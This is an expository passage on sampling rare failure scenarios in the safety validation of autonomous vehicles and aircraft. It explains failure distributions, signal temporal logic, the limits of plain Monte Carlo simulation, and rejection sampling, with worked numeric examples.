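# Sampling rare failure scenarios in safety validation: rejection sampling and constrained sampling

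## Disturbances, failures and the distribution to be sampled

Safety validation checks that a system such as a self-driving car or an aircraft collision-avoidance unit behaves safely in the conditions it will meet. Engineers do much of this in simulation, where they run the system with random influences such as sensor noise or the behaviour of other drivers and look for runs that end in failure. A well-built system fails in very few runs, so engineers who want to study failures need a way to produce them on purpose. If they also want to know which failures matter, they need them in roughly the proportions in which they would occur in ordinary operation.

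Rare failure scenarios can be sampled by rejection sampling, which draws freely and keeps only the draws that meet a condition, or by constrained sampling, which constructs only draws that meet it. Both are meant to sample from a conditional probability distribution, and most of the difficulty lies in the condition itself.

The usual setting is black-box testing, in which the tester only supplies inputs and observes outputs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls a system a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. Formal verification, which tries to prove safety against every possible disturbance, has trouble scaling to such systems because it must consider every possible execution.

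### A left turn across traffic

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, give an example small enough to calculate with. The *system under test* is a computer-controlled car that has to turn left at an intersection while another car comes towards it. The system follows the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for holding a target speed while keeping clear of the vehicle ahead, plus rules for predicting what oncoming traffic will do from turn signals and right of way. In one starting position, it is 15 m from the centre of the intersection at 9 m/s, and the oncoming car is 29 m away at 10 m/s. If nothing unusual happens, the system under test finishes its turn before the other car arrives.

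The simulator advances in steps of 0.18 seconds. At each step the oncoming car receives one of seven disturbances on top of its normal driving: nothing, a medium slowdown or speedup (1.5 m/s²), a major slowdown or speedup (3 m/s²), a toggle of its turn signal, or a toggle of its intention to turn. The sequence of disturbances over one run, x = (x₁, …, x_N), is the *disturbance trajectory*.

The *nominal distribution* p(x) is the probability model of disturbance trajectories in ordinary operation. Here "nothing" has probability 0.976 at each step, each medium change of speed has 0.01, and each of the remaining four disturbances has 0.001. The steps are independent, so p(x) is the product of the step probabilities. A run of 11 steps, about two seconds, has 7¹¹ possible trajectories, close to two billion, but the one in which nothing happens has probability 0.976¹¹, about 0.77. A trajectory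 with a major speedup in each of the first two steps and nothing afterwards has probability 0.001² × 0.976⁹, about 8 × 10⁻⁷.

Those step probabilities are a modelling choice, and every later result depends on it. Testers can build p(x) from expert judgement or data, but sometimes they use neither. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck with noise in its perception of a nearby vehicle's position. They used the worst noise that a sensor requirement would allow, rather than measurements from a real sensor. This noise follows a bell curve whose standard deviation along the road is 1 m plus 2 cm for every metre of distance, so 2 m at a range of 50 m. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement will do no worse. That seems reasonable for finding weaknesses,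 but the resulting failure probability applies to the noise the requirement allows, so it doesn't predict how often crashes will happen on the road.

The simulator is a function f that maps a disturbance trajectory x to a state trajectory s = f(x), which gives the positions, speeds and so on of everything in the scene over time. All the randomness is in x, so the same x from the same starting position always gives the same run. A *specification* ψ is a formal statement that a trajectory either satisfies or violates, and it defines what counts as safe. In the left turn, the specification is that the two cars never collide. The *failure set* E contains every x for which f(x) violates ψ.

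E is thus a set of disturbance trajectories, but it has no known formula. We can only tell whether a trajectory belongs to E by simulating it. E also changes with the starting position, since a burst of acceleration that causes a crash from 29 m away may be harmless from 60 m.

### The failure distribution

The *failure distribution* is the nominal distribution conditioned on failure:

p(x | x ∈ E) = p(x) · 1{x ∈ E} / P(E)

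The symbol 1{x ∈ E} equals 1 if x is in the failure set and 0 otherwise, and P(E) is the total nominal probability of all failing trajectories. The formula gives every safe trajectory probability zero, keeps the relative probabilities of failing trajectories unchanged, and divides by P(E) so that the probabilities sum to one. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) derive the same expression from Bayes' rule in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*.

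Suppose, for illustration, that only two of the two billion left-turn trajectories end in a collision. Trajectory A, the one above with two major speedups and no later disturbances, has probability 8 × 10⁻⁷. In trajectory B, the oncoming car toggles its turn signal at the first step and there are no disturbances afterwards, which has probability 0.001 × 0.976¹⁰, or about 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. P(E) is then about 7.9 × 10⁻⁴, and the failure distribution gives B a probability of 0.999 and A a probability of 0.001. B is 976 times as likely as A both before and after conditioning. A sampler that returned A and B equally often would produce only collisions, but it would mislead an engineer deciding which one to fix first.

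One simulator run gives the numerator of the formula for any given x. The denominator is much harder to compute because it requires a sum over all trajectories, or an integral where disturbances are continuous. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes its exact computation as intractable for complex systems, so practical samplers must use only the numerator.

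### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals a tester might have. *Falsification* means finding any x whose run violates the specification. *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the x in E with the largest p(x). *Failure probability estimation* means estimating P(E).

All three relate to the formula above. A single draw from the failure distribution is a falsifying trajectory. The distribution's peak is the most likely failure, because dividing by the constant P(E) does not move the peak. P(E) is the probability of failure.

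A counterexample shows that failure is possible, but, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out, it does not show whether the failure rate meets a required bound. Even the most likely failure does not represent all the others. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) use a toy problem in which the state is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and failure means that it lies beyond 5 in either direction. The total failure probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁷, half of it in each tail. A search for the most likely failure will settle at the edge of one tail, say at +5, which is a correct answer but gives no information about the failures in the other tail.

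How much the proportions matter depends on the task. An engineer can use any failure for debugging, however it was sampled, but to report a failure rate or rank failure types by how often they will occur, the engineer needs either samples in the right proportions or a way to correct for the wrong ones.

### Signal temporal logic

Safety requirements and human-readable descriptions of failures both need a precise language for events over time. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a common choice. Its basic formulas are comparisons such as x ≥ 2, which are true or false at each time step. These can be combined using "and", "or" and "not", along with temporal operators that apply over a time interval. The most important temporal operators here are "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇).

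Here is a short signal, the extra acceleration of the oncoming car over six steps:

| Time (s) | Added acceleration x (m/s²) | x ≥ 2? | x ≤ −1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | true | false |
| 0.18 | 3 | true | false |
| 0.36 | 0 | false | false |
| 0.54 | 0 | false | false |
| 0.72 | −1.5 | false | true |
| 0.90 | 0 | false | false |

The formula □[0 s, 0.18 s] (x ≥ 2) means that the oncoming car speeds up by at least 2 m/s² at every step from 0 to 0.18 seconds. The signal satisfies it. If the interval stretches to 0.36 seconds, the formula becomes false because the interval then includes a step without acceleration. The formula ◇[0.36 s, 0.90 s] (x ≤ −1) means that the oncoming car slows down by at least 1 m/s² at some step between 0.36 and 0.90 seconds. The signal also satisfies this formula, because of the single step at 0.72 seconds. Intervals include both endpoints, which is also the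 convention in *GradSTL* (2025), a system for using STL in machine learning.

STL also defines *robustness*, which measures how far a trajectory is from the boundary between satisfying and violating a formula. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For x ≥ 2 at one instant, robustness is x − 2. "Always" takes the smallest such value in its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. The first formula above has robustness 1, its longer version has −2, and the "eventually" formula has 0.5. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, a software library for monitoring STL, illustrate this with two controller outputs that should always stay at or below 1.1. One peaks just under the limit and has robustness +0.048, while the other overshoots and has −0.198. Some failure samplers use robustness. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating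 Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) defines failure as robustness at or below a chosen threshold, so even a safe run gives some information about how close it came to failing.

### A description is not the failure set

STL formulas have two uses in this subject. The specification ψ is a formula about the *states* that the simulator outputs. One example in the survey by Corso and colleagues requires that two aircraft never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Checking this requires running the simulator to find out where the aircraft went. A *description* φ is a formula about the *disturbances*, the random inputs to the simulator. "The oncoming car speeds up hard for the first two steps" is a description, and it can be checked from the list of disturbances alone.

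Checking that description takes far less time than checking membership of E, which requires a complete simulation. The description needs only two comparisons, which compiled code finishes in well under a microsecond. General-purpose monitoring software is slower, but not enough to matter. The slowest configuration that Yamaguchi and colleagues timed needed about half a millisecond per sample, or some 6 milliseconds for an 11-step trajectory. Warner and colleagues ran their truck planner 2,000 times under the nominal noise, which took a little over 26 hours, about 47 seconds a run, and produced no collisions. The gap is smaller for a bare-bones simulator like the one for the left turn, which will run much faster than a commercial driving stack, but it is wide for any realistic system under test.

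Checking that a trajectory satisfies a description does not establish that it ends in failure. The description specifies only part of the trajectory, the rest is random, and the system under test may still avoid failure. In one of the left-turn cases, only 16.4% of the trajectories that satisfied the best description from Corso and Kochenderfer's search ended in a collision.

The match can also fail in the other direction. In the invented world where A and B are the only collisions, let φ be "a major speedup in both of the first two steps". Trajectories that satisfy φ have a total probability of 0.001², or one in a million. A accounts for about 80% of that, so a trajectory drawn from those satisfying φ fails about four times in five. However, B does not satisfy φ, and B makes up 99.9% of the failure distribution. A good description needs both a high P(E | φ), which measures how often φ leads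 to failure, and a high P(φ | E), which measures how much of the failure probability φ covers. A high value of one does not imply a high value of the other.

Therefore, p(x | x ∈ φ) and p(x | x ∈ E) are in general different distributions, and a perfect sampler for the first may be a poor sampler for the second.

### Weights, effective sample size and distance

A sampler often draws from a *proposal distribution* q(x) that differs from the target. Three quantities describe the mismatch, and an example with two outcomes can illustrate each. In this hypothetical example, the left-turn failures begin with either a misleading turn signal or a burst of speed. Under the failure distribution, 90% are signal failures and 10% are speed failures, but the sampler produces each kind half the time.

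The *importance weight* of a draw is its target probability divided by its proposal probability. A signal failure has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a speed failure has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In 100 draws with 50 of each kind, the signal failures have a total weight of 90 and the speed failures 10, which matches the target proportions.

With real trajectories, the target contains the unknown P(E). The solution is to weight each draw by p(x) · 1{x ∈ E} / q(x), which is the correct weight multiplied by P(E), and then divide by the sum of the weights to cancel that factor. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) calls the result the self-normalised estimator. Before this division, the average weight over all draws, including safe ones with weight zero, estimates P(E). For this estimate to be unbiased, Delecki and colleagues require that q be able to produce every failing trajectory that p can.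 They also note that the best possible proposal is the failure distribution itself. Every weight would then equal P(E), so a single draw would give P(E) exactly, but writing down this proposal requires already knowing P(E).

Weights over long trajectories can become very unequal because each is a product of one factor per step. If the proposal picks uniformly among the seven left-turn disturbances, the factor is 0.976 × 7, or about 6.8, for a quiet step and 0.007 for a major disturbance. The factors for eleven quiet steps multiply to about 1.5 billion.

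*Effective sample size* measures this inequality as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the two-outcome example, the weights sum to 100 and their squares to 50 × 3.24 + 50 × 0.04 = 164, so the effective sample size is 10,000/164, or about 61. The 100 weighted draws are roughly equivalent to 61 draws from the target. If the sampler had produced 10 signal failures and 90 speed failures, the weights would have been 9 and 0.11, and the effective sample size would have dropped to about 12.

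The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the formula by finding how many direct draws would give the same variance as a weighted average. The derivation treats the quantity under study as unrelated to the weights so that the answer depends only on the weights. The result is therefore a rule of thumb and can be off for any particular quantity.

*Total variation distance* compares the two distributions before any weighting. It is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the example it is |0.9 − 0.5| = 0.4. With more outcomes, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in outcome probability.

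Total variation distance and effective sample size can rank a less useful sampler above a more useful one. A second sampler that produces only signal failures has a total variation distance of 0.1 from the target, and because its weights are all equal, its effective sample size is 100 out of 100. The even-handed sampler scores worse on both measures, but weighting can correct its output, whereas no weighting can recover the speed failures that the second sampler never produces.

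## Why ordinary simulation runs rarely fail

The simplest way to look for failures is plain Monte Carlo simulation, which draws disturbance trajectories from the nominal distribution, simulates each one and counts the runs that fail. It requires no knowledge of the failure set, and any failures it finds are exact draws from the failure distribution. The number of runs it requires depends almost entirely on p = P(E), the probability that a single run fails.

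### Waiting times and error bars

If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance that the first n all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The first failure takes 1/p runs on average, but the wait varies a lot. After 1/p runs, there is still about a 37% chance of no failure. The chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after (ln 2)/p runs, or about 0.69/p. For p = 10⁻⁹, the first failure takes a billion runs on average, and a 50% chance of seeing one takes about 693 million.

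Runs without a failure still put an upper bound on the failure probability p. The 95% upper bound after n such runs is the value of p that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives approximately ln 20/n, or 3/n. The truck planner that Warner and colleagues tested had no collisions in 2,000 runs, so the bound is 0.15%, or one run in 667. The planner may be far safer than that, but those runs can't show it. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, warns that "we did not observe failures in this sample" can mislead for this reason, and recommends stating an upper bound instead.

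Measuring p takes more runs than bounding it. The natural estimate is the number of failures divided by n. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p. Since np is the expected number of failures, the precision depends on how many failures the tester collects. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p runs. *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating rare failures of AI models, likewise gives 10 million runs for plain simulation when the probability is 10⁻⁵.

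| Failure probability p | Average wait for first failure | Even odds of a failure | Clean runs needed for a 95% bound of p | Runs for 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 693 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 69,300 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 693 million | 3 billion | 100 billion |

The truck simulation takes 47 seconds per run, so the 100 billion runs in the last row would take one machine about 150,000 years, or 10,000 machines about 15 years.

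### A highway test with 1.3 million runs

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) ran into these limits at a failure rate much higher than 10⁻⁹. They simulated a self-driving car on about 2 km of a California highway with five other vehicles controlled by models trained on recorded traffic. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision (the time left before impact at current speeds) ever fell to 0.14 seconds or less.

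Plain simulation with 1.3 million runs estimated the probability at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, about one run in 80,000, with a standard error of 25%. That error corresponds to only about 16 dangerous runs. With 100,000 runs, the estimate was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 70%, which corresponds to two dangerous runs. By the 100/p rule, a 10% error would have required about 8 million runs.

That car sensed its surroundings mainly by lidar. A second version drove from rendered camera images, which made each run about 15 times slower. The comparison for this version used only 50,000 plain runs, and the standard error was 41% even with a looser threshold of 0.22 seconds. More realistic simulators make this problem worse because the same amount of computing produces fewer runs.

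### Failure rates that aircraft and cars have to meet

The best-known requirement comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation for transport aircraft. As they quote it, this figure excludes software faults. They calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from just one of the many systems on board.

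If each run simulates one hour of flight, the last row of the table applies. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar answer by a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should put the chance of another t hours without one at 50%. The observer would need to see 10⁹ hours without a failure, or 114,000 years, to put the median time to failure at 10⁹ hours. A shorter test adds little to what the observer already believed. In their example, someone who needs a median of a million hours but tests for only a thousand must essentially have believed the median was a million hours before testing began.

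For road vehicles, the usual benchmark is the human driver. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) puts the human fatality rate at about one per 10⁸ miles. If each simulated mile counts as a run, p = 10⁻⁸, so a tester needs 300 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse. O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) quoted an older calculation that "hundreds of millions of miles" are needed, and in some scenarios hundreds of billions. The 3/n bound explains the lower figure. Detecting a small improvement can require the higher one. A 2.5% standard error, enough to notice a car that is 5% safer than a human, takes 1,600 fatalities and 160 billion miles.

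Some commentators want automated cars to be up to 100 times safer than human drivers, which Liu and Feng translate into a fatality rate below 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* that a change to the software can restart the count of test miles.

These rates are averages over all driving or flying, but a simulation can start from a riskier moment. A run that begins with a truck about to cut in has a much higher failure probability than a random mile of motorway driving. To turn that probability into a rate per mile, the tester also has to know how often such cut-ins happen.

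### Where the rarity comes from

Part of the explanation is that engineers have already removed the common failures. In Warner and colleagues' tests, a textbook driver model with the same perception noise crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial planner never crashed. Faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed first, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test records from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and a statistical model put the mean time to the next failure at 289 units. By the 130th, that mean had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054, while total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, to 74,364. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of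 execution.

The failures that remain often need several unlikely disturbances in the right order, and the probabilities multiply. In the left turn, requiring a third major speedup straight after the first two cuts the probability from one in a million to one in a billion. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) gives the example of a perception system that mislabels an object. One wrong frame may be harmless, but a run of wrong frames can be dangerous and is much less likely.

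Lipkis and Agogino built a toy problem in which failure is extremely rare. An aircraft approaches a runway in ten steps without steering. It starts at a random offset from the centre line, with standard deviation 0.1, and at each step a gust gives it a random sideways push with standard deviation 0.03. It fails if it lands more than 1 unit from the line. The landing offset is the sum of these independent amounts, so its variance is 0.1² + 10 × 0.03² = 0.019 and its standard deviation is 0.138. The limit is therefore more than seven standard deviations away, and the failure probability is 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Plain simulation would need over two trillion landings, on average, to produce one failure.

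Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the disturbances are independent. If one gust persists through the whole approach, with the same standard deviation of 0.03 at each step, the variance becomes 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.1. The aircraft then fails in about one landing out of 640, nearly four billion times as often as with independent disturbances. Real wind will be somewhere between these extremes. Lipkis and Agogino warn that leaving out even a small correlation between steps can make a real failure mode impossible to find, so a very low failure rate may partly reflect the disturbance model.

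Longer runs still rarely fail. A left-turn simulation extended to 100 steps, or 18 seconds, would contain 2.4 disturbances on average, most of them medium changes of speed. The chance of two major speedups in a row at any point is only about one in 10,000. Nearly all runs would have only a few scattered disturbances, which a competent system can handle. Crashes also tend to be brief and local. Feng and colleagues note that about 91.5% of the fatal injuries in US motor vehicle crashes in 2018 occurred in crashes with only one or two vehicles. A simulation of hundreds of cars over several hours therefore uses most of its computation on cars and moments that have no bearing on a crash.

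### Why stronger disturbances give the wrong failures

Testers can produce failures more often by making disturbances stronger or more frequent than in ordinary operation. For example, suppose two major speedups at the start of the left turn cause a collision whatever happens afterwards. If the tester picks uniformly among the seven disturbances at each step, one run in 49 will start that way, compared with one in a million under the nominal distribution.

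However, the uniform choice also applies to the nine steps that follow. Seven or eight of them will contain some disturbance that is not needed to cause the collision, so the oncoming car flicks its signal on and off, brakes hard and speeds up again within two seconds. Under the nominal distribution, a typical such sequence is more than 10²⁰ times less probable than nine quiet steps.

The runway problem shows the same effect with continuous disturbances. Everything in it is normally distributed, so the failures can be calculated exactly. Making the gusts five times as strong raises the failure rate to about 4%. The averages below are for failed landings, and offsets and gusts are positive towards the side on which the aircraft lands.

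| | Nominal gusts | Gusts five times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.04 |
| Average starting offset | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Average push per gust | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Scatter of gusts within one landing (standard deviation) | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Under the nominal gusts, a failed landing typically starts far off the line and then gets a moderate, steady push in the same direction. Under the stronger gusts, it starts almost on the line, and violent gusts in both directions happen to add up to a large displacement. An engineer who studied the failures under stronger gusts would work on gust handling, although the starting position accounts for more than half the landing error in the failures under nominal gusts.

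Under the nominal model, the typical failure from the stronger gusts is also more than 10⁶⁶ times less probable than the typical nominal failure. A factor of about 10⁴⁷ comes from scatter, meaning left and right gusts whose effects on the landing point cancel out. This factor grows with every step added to the approach, since each step adds another oversized gust.

More selective methods can add unnecessary disturbances too. Warner and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning search that received more reward for more probable noise. To cause a collision, the noise had to shift the other vehicle's perceived position to the left. The search first shifted it to the right, which Warner and colleagues describe as unnecessary and attribute to how the search maximizes reward.

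A failure usually becomes likely when a few disturbances shift in a specific way. When O'Kelly and colleagues trained a sampler to produce dangerous highway runs, the starting positions, angles and speeds it sampled had half the variance of the nominal ones. It placed the other cars so that they boxed in the car under test, and made those behind it 20% faster. Feng and colleagues change even less. Most vehicles follow their natural behaviour most of the time, and only selected vehicles make adversarial moves at selected moments. They prove that this can avoid the exponential loss of efficiency that importance sampling suffers when it alters every variable, provided that a small set of variables is critical to the failure. To find those variables, the tester must predict how the system under test will react, which Feng and colleagues do with stand-in driving models.

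## Rejection sampling: its guarantee and its cost

Suppose a tester wants trajectories that satisfy a description φ, such as a major speedup in each of the first two steps of the left turn. The target is p(x | x ∈ φ), the nominal distribution p conditioned on φ. Rejection sampling draws exactly from this target and requires only a way to sample from p and a way to check whether a trajectory satisfies φ.

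### The algorithm and why it is exact

The procedure is a short loop:

1. Draw a trajectory x from p.
2. Test whether x satisfies φ.
3. If it does, keep it. If it does not, discard it and go back to step 1.

Let P(φ) be the probability that a trajectory drawn from p satisfies φ. This is the *acceptance probability*, the chance that one draw passes the test. For the loop to end with a particular trajectory x on attempt k, the first k − 1 draws must all fail the test, and draw k must be x and must pass. The probability of this is

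(1 − P(φ))^(k−1) · p(x) · 1{x ∈ φ}

The powers of 1 − P(φ) add up to 1/P(φ), so summing over all k gives p(x) · 1{x ∈ φ} / P(φ). This is the definition of p(x | x ∈ φ), so the kept draw has exactly the right distribution. The loop restarts with fresh random numbers after each kept draw, so the kept draws are independent.

A similar argument gives the mean number of draws, m. The loop always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − P(φ) it rejects that draw and starts over. So m = 1 + (1 − P(φ)) · m, which gives m = 1/P(φ).

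The formula for attempt k multiplies a factor that depends only on k by one that depends only on x. Among trajectories that satisfy φ, one that took ten million attempts to find is therefore no more unusual than one that took ten. The share of draws that satisfy φ also gives the tester an estimate of P(φ) without additional sampling.

### Drawing from a different distribution

The loop above is a special case of a more general method, which Devroye (2006), in *Nonuniform Random Variate Generation*, credits to John von Neumann in 1951. Let t(x) be the target and q(x) a proposal distribution, and let M be a number such that t(x) ≤ M · q(x) for every x. The sampler draws x from q and keeps it with probability t(x) / (M · q(x)). The chance of drawing x and then keeping it is

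q(x) · t(x) / (M · q(x)) = t(x) / M

This is proportional to t(x), so the kept draws again follow the target exactly. Adding it up over all x gives an acceptance probability of 1/M, so each kept draw takes M draws on average. M is small when the proposal closely resembles the target. In one of Devroye's examples, the target is a normal distribution, the proposal has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and M is only √(2e/π), about 1.32.

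When the target t(x) is p(x | x ∈ φ) and the proposal is p(x), the ratio t(x)/p(x) equals 1/P(φ) for every x that satisfies φ and 0 for every other x. The smallest valid M is therefore 1/P(φ). With this M, the sampler accepts every draw that satisfies φ and rejects the rest, so it needs no random decision.

A different proposal can reduce the number of draws needed while keeping the samples exact. Suppose the sampler picks uniformly among the seven left-turn disturbances in the first two steps and uses the nominal probabilities in the other nine. One draw in 49 then starts with two major speedups, and every such draw has the same ratio of target to proposal, so M is 49. If the sampler picks uniformly in all eleven steps, M rises to 0.976⁹ × 7¹¹, about 1.6 billion. This is 1,600 times the M for the nominal distribution, because the sampler must discard nearly every draw with unnecessary disturbances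 in the last nine steps to restore the right proportions.

### Two speedups in a row

When the proposal is the nominal distribution, major speedups in two given steps have probability 0.001², or 10⁻⁶, so rejection sampling needs an average of a million draws to keep one trajectory and a billion to keep 1,000.

The tester needs far fewer draws when rejecting one step at a time. The steps are independent under p, and φ constrains each step separately, so the steps are still independent after conditioning on φ. The sampler can redraw the first step until it is a major speedup, which takes 1,000 draws on average, then do the same for the second and draw the remaining nine once each. This takes 2,009 single-step draws on average, compared with 11 million for a million complete trajectories, and the result has exactly the same distribution.

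Rejecting step by step takes fewer draws because it keeps the steps that have already succeeded. A sampler could instead abandon each trajectory at its first failed step and start again from the beginning. This avoids drawing the later steps of failed trajectories, but getting two required speedups still takes about a million single-step draws, because a failure at the second step discards a first step that took about 1,000 draws to find. With k required speedups, starting over takes about 1,000ᵏ draws, whereas rejecting step by step takes about 1,000 × k. Samplers for truncated normal distributions, which restrict a bell curve to an interval, can reject draws of a single variable in the same way.

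Step-by-step rejection depends on the steps being independent under p and on the description constraining each step separately. If a speedup at one step changes the probabilities at the next, redrawing only the failed step can distort the proportions. A description can also link steps that are independent under p. For example, "a major speedup in at least one of the first two steps" requires a major speedup in the second step only if the first step didn't have one.

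### Conditions that no draw meets

A description can also require a continuous variable to take an exact value. In the runway problem, where gusts have a standard deviation of 0.03, a tester might ask for trajectories in which the third gust is exactly 0.05. A continuous variable takes any single value with probability zero, so the loop never keeps a trajectory.

Allowing a tolerance makes the probability of acceptance positive, but the number of draws needed grows as the tolerance shrinks. About one gust in 151 is within 0.001 of the required value, and about one in 151,000 is within a millionth. If the tester requires all ten gusts to be within 0.001 of that value, rejecting whole trajectories takes about 6 × 10²¹ trajectory draws, while rejecting each gust separately takes about 1,500 gust draws.

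The loop also runs forever if φ contradicts itself, and its output does not show whether φ is impossible or just very rare. By the 3/n rule, n draws without a success only show that P(φ) is probably below 3/n. Some contradictions can be detected before sampling. *Concretization of Abstract Traffic Scene Specifications Using Metaheuristic Search* (Babikian, Semeráth and Varró, 2023) describes traffic scenes by relations between vehicles, such as "behind", "close" or "can see". Each relation between two vehicles is true, false, unknown or in error, and fixed rules derive some values from others. For example, a car that is ahead of another cannot also be behind it, so a specification that includes both relations produces an error immediately. These rules miss scenes that are impossible only on a particular map, for instance because the road is too short for the vehicles.

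### Why tolerating error saves little

Some tests can tolerate a slightly wrong distribution, but even approximate sampling needs at least on the order of 1/P(φ) draws if the sampler must output one of n independent draws from p. However the sampler chooses among them, the total variation distance between its output distribution and p(x | x ∈ φ) is at least (1 − P(φ))ⁿ, which is close to 1 when n is far smaller than 1/P(φ).

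The proof starts from the case where none of the n draws satisfies φ, which happens with probability (1 − P(φ))ⁿ. The sampler then has to output a trajectory that violates φ, although the target distribution gives such trajectories probability zero. The two distributions therefore differ by at least (1 − P(φ))ⁿ in the probability of violating φ, so their total variation distance is at least that large.

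This limit is the smallest distance that any selection rule can achieve, and a simple rule reaches it. The sampler outputs the first draw that satisfies φ, or the last of the n draws if none does. If at least one draw satisfies φ, the output follows the target distribution exactly, so the only error comes from the case where none does.

The table below gives the numbers for the two speedups when P(φ) = 10⁻⁶. The last column assumes the sampler stops as soon as a draw passes.

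| Maximum number of draws n | Smallest total variation distance | Average draws used |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.998 | 1,998 |
| 100,000 | 0.905 | 95,000 |
| 693,000 | 0.50 | 500,000 |
| 2.3 million | 0.10 | 900,000 |
| 4.6 million | 0.01 | 990,000 |

An exact sampler uses a million draws on average. If the tester tolerates a distance of ε, this rule uses (1 − ε)/P(φ), so an error of 10% saves only 10% of the draws. Even that saving is not worthwhile, because the error consists entirely of trajectories that visibly violate φ. The tester would do better to report that the search found nothing.

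Step-by-step rejection produced an exact sample from about 2,000 single-step draws, whereas choosing among 2,000 complete trajectories leaves a distance of at least 0.998. The limit doesn't apply to the step-by-step method because it assembles a new trajectory from separately drawn steps, using the knowledge that φ restricts each step separately. Substantial savings require knowledge of this kind, since a sampler that can only check whether a finished draw passes can only choose among the draws it has made.

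Devroye gives an example in which knowing the shape of a density greatly reduces the number of draws. Take a probability density f on the interval from 0 to 1 that never increases and has height M at 0. With a uniform proposal, rejection sampling takes M draws on average per accepted sample. Because f never increases, the area under it from 0 to x is at least x · f(x). The total area is 1, so f(x) is at most 1/x. A proposal proportional to the smaller of M and 1/x therefore takes only 1 + ln M draws on average. When M is one million, this reduces the average from a million draws to about 15.

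### The general result of Block and Polyanskiy

In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) study how many independent draws from any proposal distribution a sampler needs to select one whose distribution is within total variation distance ε of any target. If the ratio of target density to proposal density never exceeds M, the chance that ordinary rejection sampling keeps none of n draws is at most e^(−n/M), so M · ln(1/δ) draws are enough to keep at least one with probability at least 1 − δ.

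They are mainly interested in targets for which no finite M exists, where approximation helps. The sampler ignores the part of the target where the ratio is very large and uses rejection for the rest. Suppose 99% of a target's probability lies where the ratio is at most 10, and the other 1% where it is a million. Exact rejection takes a million draws on average. A sampler that ignores the 1% takes about 10, and its total variation distance from the target is 0.01.

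This does not work for conditioning on φ because the ratio is 1/P(φ) everywhere in φ, so there is no small region with a higher ratio to leave out. If the sampler ignores half of φ, its error is 0.5 and its acceptance probability also halves.

Block and Polyanskiy state their bounds in terms of f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. For the χ²-divergence, a number of draws proportional to the divergence divided by ε is sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. The χ²-divergence between p(x | x ∈ φ) and p is 1/P(φ) − 1, so for the two speedups and ε = 0.1 this gives roughly 10 million draws, compared with the 2.3 million in the table. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another member of the family, the bound grows exponentially and comes to about 10⁶⁰ draws. Both bounds are much higher than the table's figure because each must hold for every pair of distributions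 with the given divergence, including targets with much sharper peaks than this one. Block and Polyanskiy also prove that, for some pairs, no selection rule can do much better.

One step in their proof applies directly to φ. The output can satisfy φ only if at least one of the n draws does, which has probability at most n · P(φ). The total variation distance is therefore at least 1 − n · P(φ). For the two speedups with 500,000 draws, this bound is 0.5, while the exact limit is 0.61.

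### When a million draws is cheap

Whether 1/P(φ) draws is too many depends on how much work each draw requires. Testing φ does not require the simulator, so the tester can simulate only the trajectories that pass. If drawing and testing one trajectory takes time c and simulating it takes time s, the average time per simulated trajectory is c/P(φ) + s.

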